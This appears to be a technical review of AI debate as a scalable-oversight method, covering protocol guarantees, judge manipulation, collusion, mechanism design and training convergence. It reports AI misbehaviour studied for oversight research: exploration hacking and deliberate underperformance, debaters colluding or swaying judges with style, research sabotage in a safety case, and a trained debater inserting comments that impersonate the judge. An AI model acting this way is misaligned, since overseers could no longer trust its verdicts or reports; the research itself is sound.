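Every problem of this kind has a mirror image, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights on the sub-claims instead. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more, and tries to

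minimise Σ t_i, where the weights of the sub-claims in each error set add up to at least 1.

The two totals are equal by a standard theorem. The second version is the useful one for Bob because he draws each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

In the example, he gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. Every error set contains at least 17 of them, so its weight is at least 1, and the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. The other 33 papers get no weight, since an error in one of them would only strengthen Alice's case.

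| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 17 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 1 | 50 |
| All of q sub-claims are true | 1 | q |
| A definition is right, and 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 1 | 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9 |

In the last row, a single error can overturn the conclusion, but the sensitivity is still low. Bob gives the definition a weight of 1, so he draws it about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2% of the time. AISI points out that most real computations have at least one such weak point. For example, Alice may have to spell out what a vague question means before she collects any evidence, and a mistake there invalidates everything that follows. The original theorems for prover-estimator debate assumed that everyone, including Bob, already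 knew the truth about these parts. With sensitivity checks, each weak point adds only 1 to the total, so an argument can have a few and still have low sensitivity.

The single-system method in *How to Avoid Debate* also requires arguments to survive some errors, but it checks all answers with equal probability. In the last row, checking this way would lead Bob to a false definition only 1% of the time.

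The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, trace it to two independent sources, which both showed that it equals an older measure, randomised certificate complexity, up to a constant factor. Randomised certificate complexity is roughly the number of randomly chosen entries that a checker must compare with the truth to expose a record that leads to the wrong result.

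Bob's calculation may be difficult if the agreed rule is complicated. The dual has a separate condition for every error set, and 99 sub-claims can form more than 10^29 error sets. For a majority vote, symmetry reduces the problem to one division. The protocol therefore suits simple rules best, and simple rules are also easier for people to agree on in advance.

Bob can't win by falsely calling Alice's argument fragile, because the rules can require him to list the error sets and weights behind his figure. For an argument with q sub-claims, he needs at most q sets. If Alice relies on 50 of 99 papers, he lists those 50 and points out that an error in any one reverses her conclusion.

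### Why a lie has a known chance of reaching the judge

Suppose Alice's claim is false, but her argument passes the check.

1. Her answers imply a false conclusion, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. Correcting all the wrong answers would give the true conclusion, which is the opposite of hers. The wrong answers therefore form an error set, and their weights add up to at least 1.
3. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.
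4. The debate then continues with another false claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level.

After d levels, there is a probability of at least 1/ρ^d that the person faces a false claim and Alice loses. This holds however much computing power Alice has, even if no one knows where her errors are.

If ρ is 4 and d is 3, Bob has a chance of at least 1 in 64 of catching a lie in each run. The chance that he misses it in all of 293 independent runs is at most (63/64)^293, or about 1%. A full three-level tree with 99 sub-claims per claim has 970,299 leaves.

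The two limits also restrict how well Alice can hide an error. The 2020 construction hides one false claim among 1,024 by using ten splits, each with a sensitivity of only 2. With three levels and a threshold of 4, she can't reduce the chance of detection below 1 in 64. She also can't argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. That argument requires every range of numbers to be free of factors, so the threshold allows her at most four ranges per split, and after three splits each of the 64 ranges is still far too large for anyone to check.

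The new protocol saves work for the debaters but not for the judge. Its 293 runs take up to 293 human answers, whereas doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with one. But doubly-efficient debate would require Alice to write out the whole tree and Bob to check it. Under the new protocol, Alice states at most 87,021 sub-claims across all 293 runs.

An honest Alice has little room for mistakes. The theorem assumes that she knows the answer to every sub-claim and that human judgement gives one fixed answer to each question. If the person disagrees with her about 1% of the claims that reach the last round, she will lose at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. A designer who rejected every answer after a single loss would therefore reject most honest ones. It would be fairer to compare how often she loses with how often an honest debater should lose, but that would take many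 more runs.

### How the guarantee differs from the earlier one

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary for prover-estimator debate. Three months later, Li and colleagues gave a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems.

In prover-estimator debate, the theorem limits only Alice's average reward, and a few lies on important questions may barely lower that average. In the new protocol, each lie gives Alice at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing that debate. A designer worried about one answer can repeat the debate on that question until a lie would almost certainly have been exposed.

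The equilibrium is also stronger. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he is always close to his best reply when she learns from a debate. In the new protocol, Bob's procedure is the same whatever Alice does, so he can't fall behind as she changes.

The new Bob's task is also far smaller. The corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate allows Bob's strategy to grow in proportion to 8^q, where q is the number of sub-claims. For 99 sub-claims, that is about 10^89. With a majority rule, the new Bob needs only one division and a random number.

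Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is true for Alice when she has a suitable argument, because she always wins, but it is only approximately true for Bob. If Alice usually put her error in the first paper, Bob would do better in a single run by going straight to that paper than by drawing at random. After enough repetitions the difference almost disappears, because drawing at random also catches her nearly every time.

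A short program could carry out Bob's procedure, so the protocol doesn't need a second AI system. Without one, it is more like a random audit of a single system than a debate. It still has an advantage over the method in *How to Avoid Debate*, which needs the whole computation laid out at the start, because here Alice writes only the branches that Bob draws. A trained Bob who recognised a false sub-claim could pursue it directly and win far more often than the theorem guarantees, though the proof doesn't use this ability.

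### Why no black-box protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a fixed tree of sub-claims in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf is a different question. They favour the checking side by making Bob honest, having him work with the judge, and letting both see the whole tree and ask Alice anything. Bob and the judge may make m queries to human judgement, counting both questions to people and Bob's predictions of what people would say.

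For any such checker, there is another way people might have answered that reverses the conclusion, but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. The reasoning is short:

1. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the conclusion has a sensitivity of at least ρ^d to errors at the leaves.
2. Take the weighted list of error sets that gives this value, and draw one set at random in proportion to the weights. The sets that contain any particular leaf have a combined weight of at most 1, so the drawn set contains that leaf with probability at most 1/ρ^d.
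3. The checker's m queries therefore touch the drawn set with probability at most m/ρ^d.
4. If they miss it, the checker gets the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker that is right 99% of the time in both cases needs at least 63 queries (0.98 × 64, rounded up). The protocol uses 293, just under five times as many. For a fixed level of confidence, this ratio stays about the same however large the tree is, so there is little room to improve the protocol's query count.

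This lower bound applies to every tree that meets the conditions, whereas many lower bounds show only that the hardest problems of some kind take a lot of work. That is why Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. The leaves must have different questions, because if they all had the same one, a single answer would settle them all.

The bound applies to the work of checking a given tree, and Alice may be able to find another tree that takes less work to check. To show that a number is prime, for example, she can use the quick test instead of ruling out every possible factor. Doubly-efficient debate is also consistent with the bound because, although a person answers only one question, Bob has to predict the answers at all the leaves.

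A similar result applies to checking a single system. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows that no short argument can establish the results of computations in general if those computations consult a random black box, even if the checker can ask questions and the liar has limited computing power. If the result depends on every answer from the box, the checker has to look at every answer.

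### What would have to be relaxed

One way around the lower bound is to assume that human judgement has some structure. The strongest methods for questioning a single system would require someone to "read the code" of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

*How to Avoid Debate* shows that if the black box is a polynomial of low degree, one query is enough to check even a fragile computation. The AI system commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its queries to the box and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. It then proves cryptographically that these answers lead to its conclusion. The checker picks a random point u and tests whether the box returns F(u) when given G(u). If even one recorded answer is wrong, F differs from the polynomial formed by applying the box to G, so the two disagree at almost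 every point. One test is therefore almost certain to detect an error that would be nearly impossible to find among a million separate answers.

This could work for a database, which mathematicians can extend into such a polynomial. But the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy must first process the whole database. It doesn't work for people, who can answer questions but can't evaluate a polynomial that extends their answers. *How to Avoid Debate* presents the result as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate. Human judgement may be partly learnable in this way. If people reliably answered similar questions in similar ways, one answer would give information about many others, and the lower bound would no longer apply.

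A protocol might also use what Bob knows. The lower bound assumes that he can look up any leaf but can't tell which ones are suspicious, though an experienced reviewer often can. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes had asked for something similar, a protocol that accepts a fragile argument if the debaters could easily tell which branch contained a flaw. Nobody has yet found one that also stops Alice from choosing branches where they can't tell.

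AISI proposes distinguishing accidental mistakes from strategic ones. The proofs treat every error as if an adversary had placed it where it would do the most harm, but an honest debater's mistakes are probably less damaging. If a protocol had to prevent only deliberate errors, it might be able to accept less stable arguments, though this has not yet been proved.

### Honest arguments that still lose

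Like prover-estimator debate, the protocol doesn't help with claims that need every part to be true. To be 99% sure of catching a lie about a single security hole among a program's 1,000 parts, Bob would need 4,603 runs, and checking all 1,000 parts once would be quicker. Grouping the parts differently doesn't change this, because the lower bound depends on the 1,000 answers at the bottom, not on how Alice arranges them.

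Adding redundancy doesn't help either, although *How to Avoid Debate* suggests it as a way to make fragile tasks robust. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, which gives it a sensitivity of 10. If Alice asks about each claim in three different wordings and goes by the majority, two wrong answers are enough to overturn a claim, so each of the 30 answers has a weight of one half and the sensitivity rises to 15. The sensitivity goes up because the check allows for errors in the worst possible places, whereas majority votes protect only against independent errors.

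AISI asks whether theorems from computer science that turn unreliable computations into reliable ones could apply to arguments in ordinary language. That would require some assurance that errors are independent, which is hard to get when the debater supplies the evidence. An AI system could offer many findings that seem independent but all rest on the same source.

The rule also rejects close calls. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a conclusion, an honest Alice who says "most papers support it" is right but still loses. She can avoid this by claiming less. The claim that between 40 and 60 papers support the conclusion stays true despite ten errors in either direction, so its sensitivity is 99/11, or 9. Widening the range to between 25 and 75 papers lowers the sensitivity to 99/26, or about 3.8, which passes a threshold of 4. The rule therefore encourages her to be only as precise as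 her evidence allows, which is reasonable for a disputed scientific question but doesn't much help someone who has to make a yes-or-no decision.

For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that the Lean program can check, and keeping debate for claims that need human judgement. That still leaves out long chains of informal reasoning. If a legal argument has 20 steps that must all hold and Alice presents them together, its sensitivity is 20, far above a threshold of 4. Lean can't check the argument either, because it can't determine whether a judge would accept the argument's reading of a contract.

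## Manipulation that a guarantee of correct verdicts does not cover

A manipulative debater may seek a wrong verdict, or may only try to distort the judge's beliefs. The theorems limit only wrong verdicts. They also treat people's answers to small questions as the standard of truth, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out. A debater can therefore mislead people in several ways without contradicting the proofs.

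### When most people give the same wrong answer

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it gives the right result 99% of the time. A patient tests positive, and Alice claims that the patient is probably ill. The debate narrows to whether a positive result makes illness more likely than not. The correct answer is no, though many people would say yes. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, while 999 of the 99,900 healthy people also test positive. So only 99 of the 1,098 positive results, or about 9%, come from people who are ill.

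Doubly-efficient debate works here exactly as proved. Alice writes "yes" in her record because she correctly predicts what a person would say. Bob disputes the entry, the judge asks a person, the person wrongly says "yes", and Alice wins. Asking more people makes the error more likely. If 80% of people would say "yes", a majority vote of 101 people will be wrong almost every time.

Bob's best response is to replace the question with the counts above, which most people can check. The 2019 rules allow this because both debaters build arguments. In the later protocols, the question is broken down by Alice or by instructions fixed in advance, so the designer has to make sure the breakdown ends in questions people answer well.

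Buhl, Pfau and colleagues treat systematic human error as a weak point in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it as an open problem for prover-estimator debate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can cause such errors in scalable oversight generally.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a rule for errors that nobody can locate in advance. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of the questions in some pool. Bob may then mark up to a fraction ε of the pool as questions whose human answers he rejects, and replace any of those answers with his own.

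If ε is 1%, Bob can mark questions about positive tests for rare diseases and change their answers from "yes" to "no". But a dishonest Bob can change answers too, so an honest Alice needs an argument that still works when the answers to any 1% of the questions in the pool are wrong. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has such an argument. Irving expects a useful version of this result to hold for debaters with limited computing power, but hasn't proved it.

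Bob's full list of marks would be far too long to write down, so Irving borrows a technique from cross-examination and saves a copy of Bob at the start. The software queries this copy on whether to reject each question, resets it after every answer, and tests it on random questions from the pool to check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy has to work out a consistent policy before the debate begins, which may be very hard.

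Choosing the pool is harder. If it contains the questions people normally face, trained debaters may steer towards strange ones. People could be wrong about only 0.5% of ordinary questions and still be wrong about most of those they are asked in debates. If the pool instead contains the questions that debates produce, designers can sample it easily, but they have less reason to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

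A reader raised another objection with an analogy from computing. Suppose the debate is about whether one program ever stops, and the pool contains questions about all programs. Everything relevant to this program is a tiny part of the pool, so Bob can overwrite all of it and an honest Alice has little chance. The same could happen with any specialised subject. This seems to mean that the pool has to be about as narrow as the debate, and that someone has to estimate the error rate for each subject separately.

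The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. The second method finds the most protection that still leaves debate useful, which may be less than the designer needs.

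Zhang and colleagues instead have a person question a single AI system, and the person may make mistakes while checking its answers. Their guarantee needs limits on how often a check goes wrong. Suppose each check passes a false claim at most half the time and fails a true one 1% of the time. After seven checks, a false claim survives less than 1% of the time and a true one about 93% of the time. More checks would catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. However, the limits have to hold whatever the system says, and a shared bias can break them. If nearly everyone misreads the medical test, the person learns little more from seven checks of that kind than from one.

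### How much presentation sways a judge

A judge can also be wrong because of how a debater presents an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches by making them longer, adding jargon, adding logical fallacies, or reordering information to anchor the judge's view.

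Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each style had too few judges to establish an effect.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some of the gap may come from differences between the stories.

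The main result is good evidence that style can sway people who read a whole debate. It probably understates how well an opponent can counter this, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged and nobody replied to the fallacies or the jargon. They also kept only the rewritten debates that moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Readers who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. This suggests that an opponent who pointed out the trick might have helped, although careful readers may just be better at both spotting manipulation and judging debates.

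Protocols that narrow the dispute to one step have a stronger defence against manipulation, because the judge doesn't need to read the speeches. The experiment didn't test such a protocol. It also assigned styles to the models, so it can't show whether debaters would learn them. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes judge hacking as the default outcome of training unless the rules restrict the players.

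More encouragingly, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people corrected their judgements through debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. AI judges were less consistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Replacing people with AI judges is therefore not an obvious way to avoid human bias.

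Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. In their study, judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Judges might learn this habit from a checklist, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Choosing among true claims

Suppose a city council asks whether a new tram line will cost less than $200 million, and the correct answer is yes. Alice can win by citing a bid from any one of three builders. If she cites only one builder and adds several true, favourable facts about it, the council gets the right answer but also ends up favouring that builder. Bob has no reason to mention the other two, because his reward depends only on the verdict about cost.

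The theorems allow this freedom because they require only that some winning argument exists. When there are many, the rules don't determine which one Alice uses. Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate. They show that a debater can keep winning while choosing among acceptable statements to serve an unrelated aim, and that an extra consistency check reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

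Omissions that affect the verdict are much less of a problem. If Alice leaves out a cost that would take the total above $200 million, Bob wins by mentioning it. In the model that Kovařík and Carey studied, either debater alone can reveal everything relevant if the debate is long enough. Under the rule that Barnes and Christiano added for misleading implications, Bob can argue that Alice's claims are true but don't support her answer.

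Selective evidence is harder to expose when a debater omits how the findings are related. If ten true findings all come from one data set, Bob can say so, but the judge still has to decide how strongly they support the claim together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post from UK AISI, warns that debate may fail on difficult research tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

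A defender of debate can reply that limiting a manipulator to true claims takes away much of its power. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. But conspiracy theories are false, so they are hard to argue for without false claims. Persuading someone to prefer one of three competent builders requires no false claims, and the experiment provides little evidence about such cases.

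Narrow debates also help here. If people see only the one step that Bob disputes, Alice has little opportunity to shape their other beliefs. But the council then couldn't read the rest of her argument, and it may want to know why the tram will cost what it does.

Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, propose a game that removes the free choice itself. They have in mind tasks with many good solutions, such as research advice, where a misaligned system could give sound advice every time and still never mention a certain gap in the experiments. The game works as follows:

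1. Bob secretly picks a test that labels outputs as harmful or harmless.
2. Alice produces an output without seeing the test.
3. If the test labels her output harmless, she wins.
4. If the test labels it harmful, Bob wins only if he can produce an equally good output that passes.

Any predictable habit of Alice's gives Bob something to label as harmful, so with unlimited computing power, her equilibrium strategy is to pick at random from all the best outputs. Pfau and Irving assume that every harmful output has a harmless neighbour that scores about as well. Under that assumption, at least half of her outputs are harmless.

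One commenter objected that this could push a well-behaved Alice into being harmful half the time. The reply was that most of Bob's possible tests are unrelated to harm, and that the main purpose is to stop Alice from pursuing one hidden aim across many tasks. If she writes 20 reports and each independently has at most an even chance of favouring her preferred builder, the chance that all 20 do is below one in a million. This helps against slow, cumulative influence but gives little protection when a single report decides who gets the contract.

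The commenter preferred to penalise outputs that differ from what a person would have written. This discourages strange choices more directly, but it requires people who can do the task and may limit the system to their level.

### When both debaters gain from the same outcome

The cases so far assume that Bob wants Alice to lose. *AI safety via debate* made the rewards strictly opposed so that each debater would want the other to lose. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a post from July 2020, explains how sensible-looking changes can undo this opposition, such as penalising both debaters when the judge ends up confused.

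Suppose Bob has a 50% chance of winning and notices a serious flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise his chance to 55% if the judge understands it, but there is a 10% risk that the judge gets confused.

| | Bob stays silent | Bob mentions the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A confused judge flips a coin | 50% | 54.5% |
| Both debaters lose if the judge is confused | 50% | 49.5% |

Under the second rule, Bob does better by keeping quiet about a flaw that the judge needs to know about. Rewarding both debaters for good answers creates a similar conflict, because each then has something to lose by attacking the other.

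Opposed scores may not stop debaters from cooperating to manipulate the judge if training gives them aims that differ slightly from the score. Commenters on the post pointed out that two such systems might both prefer some outcome to an ordinary debate, and work together to persuade the judge to bring it about. Different beliefs can also lead debaters with opposed aims to cooperate. If Alice thinks a sweet is chocolate and Bob, who hates her, thinks it is poison, both are happy for her to eat it.

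The post's defence is that the debaters are copies of one model, so they should have the same beliefs and the same distorted idea of winning. This removes most cases like the poisoned sweet. But the copies also share any other preferences from training, such as a wish to favour one builder, and shared preferences make collusion attractive. Copying the model therefore helps only if both debaters care more about winning than about any other preference they share.

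### Designing rewards for systems with unknown aims

In mechanism design, economists study how to get honest behaviour from people whose aims are private. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this field to AI systems whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. Two of its results are directly relevant to debaters whose aims differ from what they are scored on.

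In one case, two systems have access to the true value of some quantity, but each has its own bias towards reporting a different figure. Suppose the true value is 100, and the first system is biased towards reporting 106 and the second towards reporting 98. If a designer only penalises disagreement, the reports will move closer together, but towards 102, the midpoint of 106 and 98.

Bergemann and colleagues also use knowledge of how the systems' biases are related. Suppose the designer knows that the second system's bias always has the opposite sign to the first's and is a third of its size. The designer could then work out both biases from the gap between them. If the first bias minus the second is 8, for example, the biases must be +6 and −2. The researchers design rewards that depend on the difference between the two reports and cancel the biases it implies. In this example, one choice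 of rewards leads the systems to report 100.4 and 99.6, and steeper rewards bring the reports as close to 100 as the designer likes. The designer doesn't have to know the truth or either system's bias.

The known relationship between the systems' biases is essential. If both systems had a hidden bias toward saying 106, they would agree perfectly, be rewarded as if neither were biased, and both say 106. Copies of one model are likely to share a bias in this way. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to set the rewards when the biases can take any combination of values.

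The other result uses peer scoring. Each system describes its own aims and abilities, and its description implies a prediction of what the other will say. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate predictions. If the rewards can be as large as necessary and the designer knows what each type of system believes about the others, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, and the systems will carry out any behaviour they are capable of. The researchers call this a benchmark, which seems right, since no designer knows a model's beliefs about other models in that much detail. The result also doesn't rule out equilibria in which both systems lie.

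A more practical result applies to biased supervisors. A weak monitor can see how biased a stronger system is, and chooses that system's rewards from a menu. The monitor may also be biased, and the designer knows only the most biased it could be. By putting the right extreme options on the menu, the designer can make any misreport of the stronger system's bias lead that system to do something very bad by the monitor's own standards, so the monitor does best by reporting accurately.

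Rewarding honesty works on a monitor who knows the facts but has the wrong aims. It will not correct the mistaken belief of the people who misread the medical test, because they already have the right aims.

### Knowledge without a step-by-step argument

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowing something through step-by-step reasoning from knowing it by generalising from data. A model trained on a million medical scans may recognise a tumour from a texture that no doctor has described. Debaters can examine the model's reasoning about treatment, but there may be no steps behind the recognition for anyone to examine.

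A manipulative debater can defend a plan it expects to fail. When a model recommends a plan, Barnes and Christiano want it to reveal what it expects the plan to do. Suppose both debaters recognise, from experience of similar cases, that a plan will probably fail. Alice can defend it with a tidy argument, while Bob, like an expert who suspects an obfuscated argument, can't explain why he doubts it.

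Lechner and colleagues argue that this is the more important case. According to a widely held thesis, an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of problems in the classes that debate theorists study. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. The conclusion is a little too strong, because no human judge can check a billion easy steps either, and debate can help with that. But their argument suggests that the complexity results describe only part of what AI systems will know that people don't.

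One theory treats debate as a learning problem. The debaters don't know at first which arguments will convince the judge, and they see only the verdicts, never the correct answers. In this setting, opposing debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed.

In one example, everyone knows the right answer to nearly every question, but the judge accepts it only with one of two arguments, and nobody can tell which in advance. A proposer can't guarantee losing fewer than half of these debates. The judge always decides one other question correctly, so a single debate reveals its answer. A proposer that cares only about its worst-case record has no incentive to remember this answer, because losing half its debates is already the best it can guarantee. It can keep guessing on that question and be wrong half the time. Cooperating debaters, who both want correct answers, make at most one mistake.

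The example shows a defect in the worst-case objective more than in opposition itself, because a proposer that also tried to win the easy debates would learn the answer immediately. Cooperation also brings back the danger described in the 2020 post. Lechner and colleagues assume that the cooperating debaters want to learn the truth, but debate uses opposed rewards because nobody can assume that.

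Their results on judge error are more worrying. In another example, if the judge never errs, cooperating debaters average fewer than nine mistakes, however many questions they face. If the judge gives an average of 1,000 false verdicts, they average at least 1,500 mistakes, whatever strategy they use. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each question, the number of mistakes stays close to the number of false answers. In debate, there can be many times more mistakes than false verdicts, because one false verdict can mislead the debaters about which arguments to trust.

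After their work on debate, Barnes and Christiano turned to other methods, including "learning the prior", in which a model searches for background beliefs that people find plausible and that predict the data well.

A defender could also try to bring the model's track record into the debate. Suppose the judge will trust the model's reading of scans if it was right in at least 80 of 100 past cases, and the record shows it was right in 95. The conclusion fails only if at least 16 of those successes are false, so the argument has a sensitivity of 95/16, or about 5.9, and Bob can check individual cases against later biopsies. The argument also depends on the claim that the new scan is similar to the old ones, which raises the sensitivity to about 6.9. This claim is the hardest to check, because the model may judge similarity by the same texture that nobody can describe.

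## Whether training leads debaters to the honest strategy

The theorems about debate describe debaters who play well, but a trained model plays whatever strategy its rewards have reinforced, which may be far from the best one. UK AISI uses the term "asymptotic guarantees" for proofs that a process would produce a system with a desired property if it had enough resources, such as training time and good human data. The institute pairs these proofs with separate evidence that training will converge.

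In 2025, Buhl and colleagues set out what that evidence would have to cover by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper.

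### From equilibrium to honest behaviour

The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Buhl and colleagues break these down further. They define a correct answer as the result of an imagined full debate, which works through every argument and counterargument and asks a (simulated) person to judge each line. This debate would be impractical to run, so the actual protocol is a shortcut to the same result.

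| Step in the argument | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models of realistic size can play near equilibrium | A theorem about the protocol | Proved for prover-estimator debate, but Bob may have to be enormous |
| Training has settled | Rewards stop rising and outputs look reasonable | Testable |
| It settled near best play | The models explored fully | Assumed |
| Near best play, answers match the full debate | A theorem about the protocol | Proved on average, for stable arguments |
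| The full debate reaches the truth | Trial debates and red-teaming | Partly testable |
| Small errors don't change its result | None yet | Assumed |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on the agent's real work | Depends on frequent retraining |
| A few errors can't do great harm | Analysis of possible attacks | Argued for this one setting |

A low average error rate does not by itself rule out sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes at least 20 bad actions, and an agent takes 500 actions per run with an error rate of 1%. It makes five errors per run on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is below one in a million. But the average would also be 1% if the agent made no errors in three runs out of four and 20 in the fourth. Frequent retraining might catch such a burst early, but only if the judge recognises the errors.

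Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They offer it mainly as a way to find out which evidence is missing.

### The assumption that models explore

The weakest claim is that training settled near best play. Training can stall at a strategy that no small change would improve, even though a very different strategy would do much better. As evidence that training could find the better one, Buhl and colleagues cite the fact that a computer can quickly solve a Stackelberg game whose strategies fit in a table. A language model's strategies don't fit in any table, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a lot of uncertainty.

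They suspect that the main cause of stalling would be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. They call this suspicion "mostly a hunch".

A developer would therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get one. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas, some of which involve examining the model's internals. Another is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If she had been avoiding good strategies, Bob should learn to beat her, so a steady reward for Alice would be reassuring. But Bob is a copy of the same model, so he may be avoiding the same arguments.

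This approach has an advantage over looking for hidden bad intentions, which are hard even to define, because a developer only has to show that the model is pursuing its reward. Showing this is reassuring only if the reward is accurate, since a model that explores more against a faulty judge will find more of the judge's faults.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can resist reinforcement learning in this way. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) then studied debate specifically, with small models and multiple-choice questions. They made models underperform on one topic and found that training removed the habit more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer. In longer debates, improvement on other topics stopped carrying over to this one. Skilful deception wasn't the main cause of the slowdown, since the models underperformed clumsily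 and judges often penalised them.

A model can therefore keep a bad habit without any successful plan to protect it. In a companion post, Brown and colleagues list the conditions for training to remove one. Training must include situations where the habit appears, and the model must sometimes act differently in them. Acting differently must change the reward, the algorithm must turn that change into an update, and the update must carry over to new situations. An ordinary flaw in the set-up can prevent any of these conditions from being met.

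In *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking*, Greenblatt (2025) suggests training critics intensively on flaws that people have inserted or already know about. This would show whether a critic reports those kinds of flaw, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether it reports flaws that only it can see.

### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

Most debate experiments with language models in 2024 did not train the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarizes their results as showing that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but gave no consistent benefit when the judge had the same information. Experiments without training can't show how much judge hacking will develop, because debaters learn to exploit a judge's errors during training.

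In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind measured judge hacking during training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and it stayed fixed during training. It gave eight verdicts on each exchange. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

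The researchers used the official answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained Alice on them directly.

| Source of Alice's reward | Her peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no opponent | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The official answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the official answers. More usefully, it kept accuracy near its peak. Without Bob, accuracy fell as training went on while the judge's approval kept rising, so a developer with no official answers couldn't have told when to stop.

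When Alice trained without her opponent, Bob, she learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's or Bob's. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice didn't develop these tricks when she trained with Bob, though she still took unjustified shortcuts.

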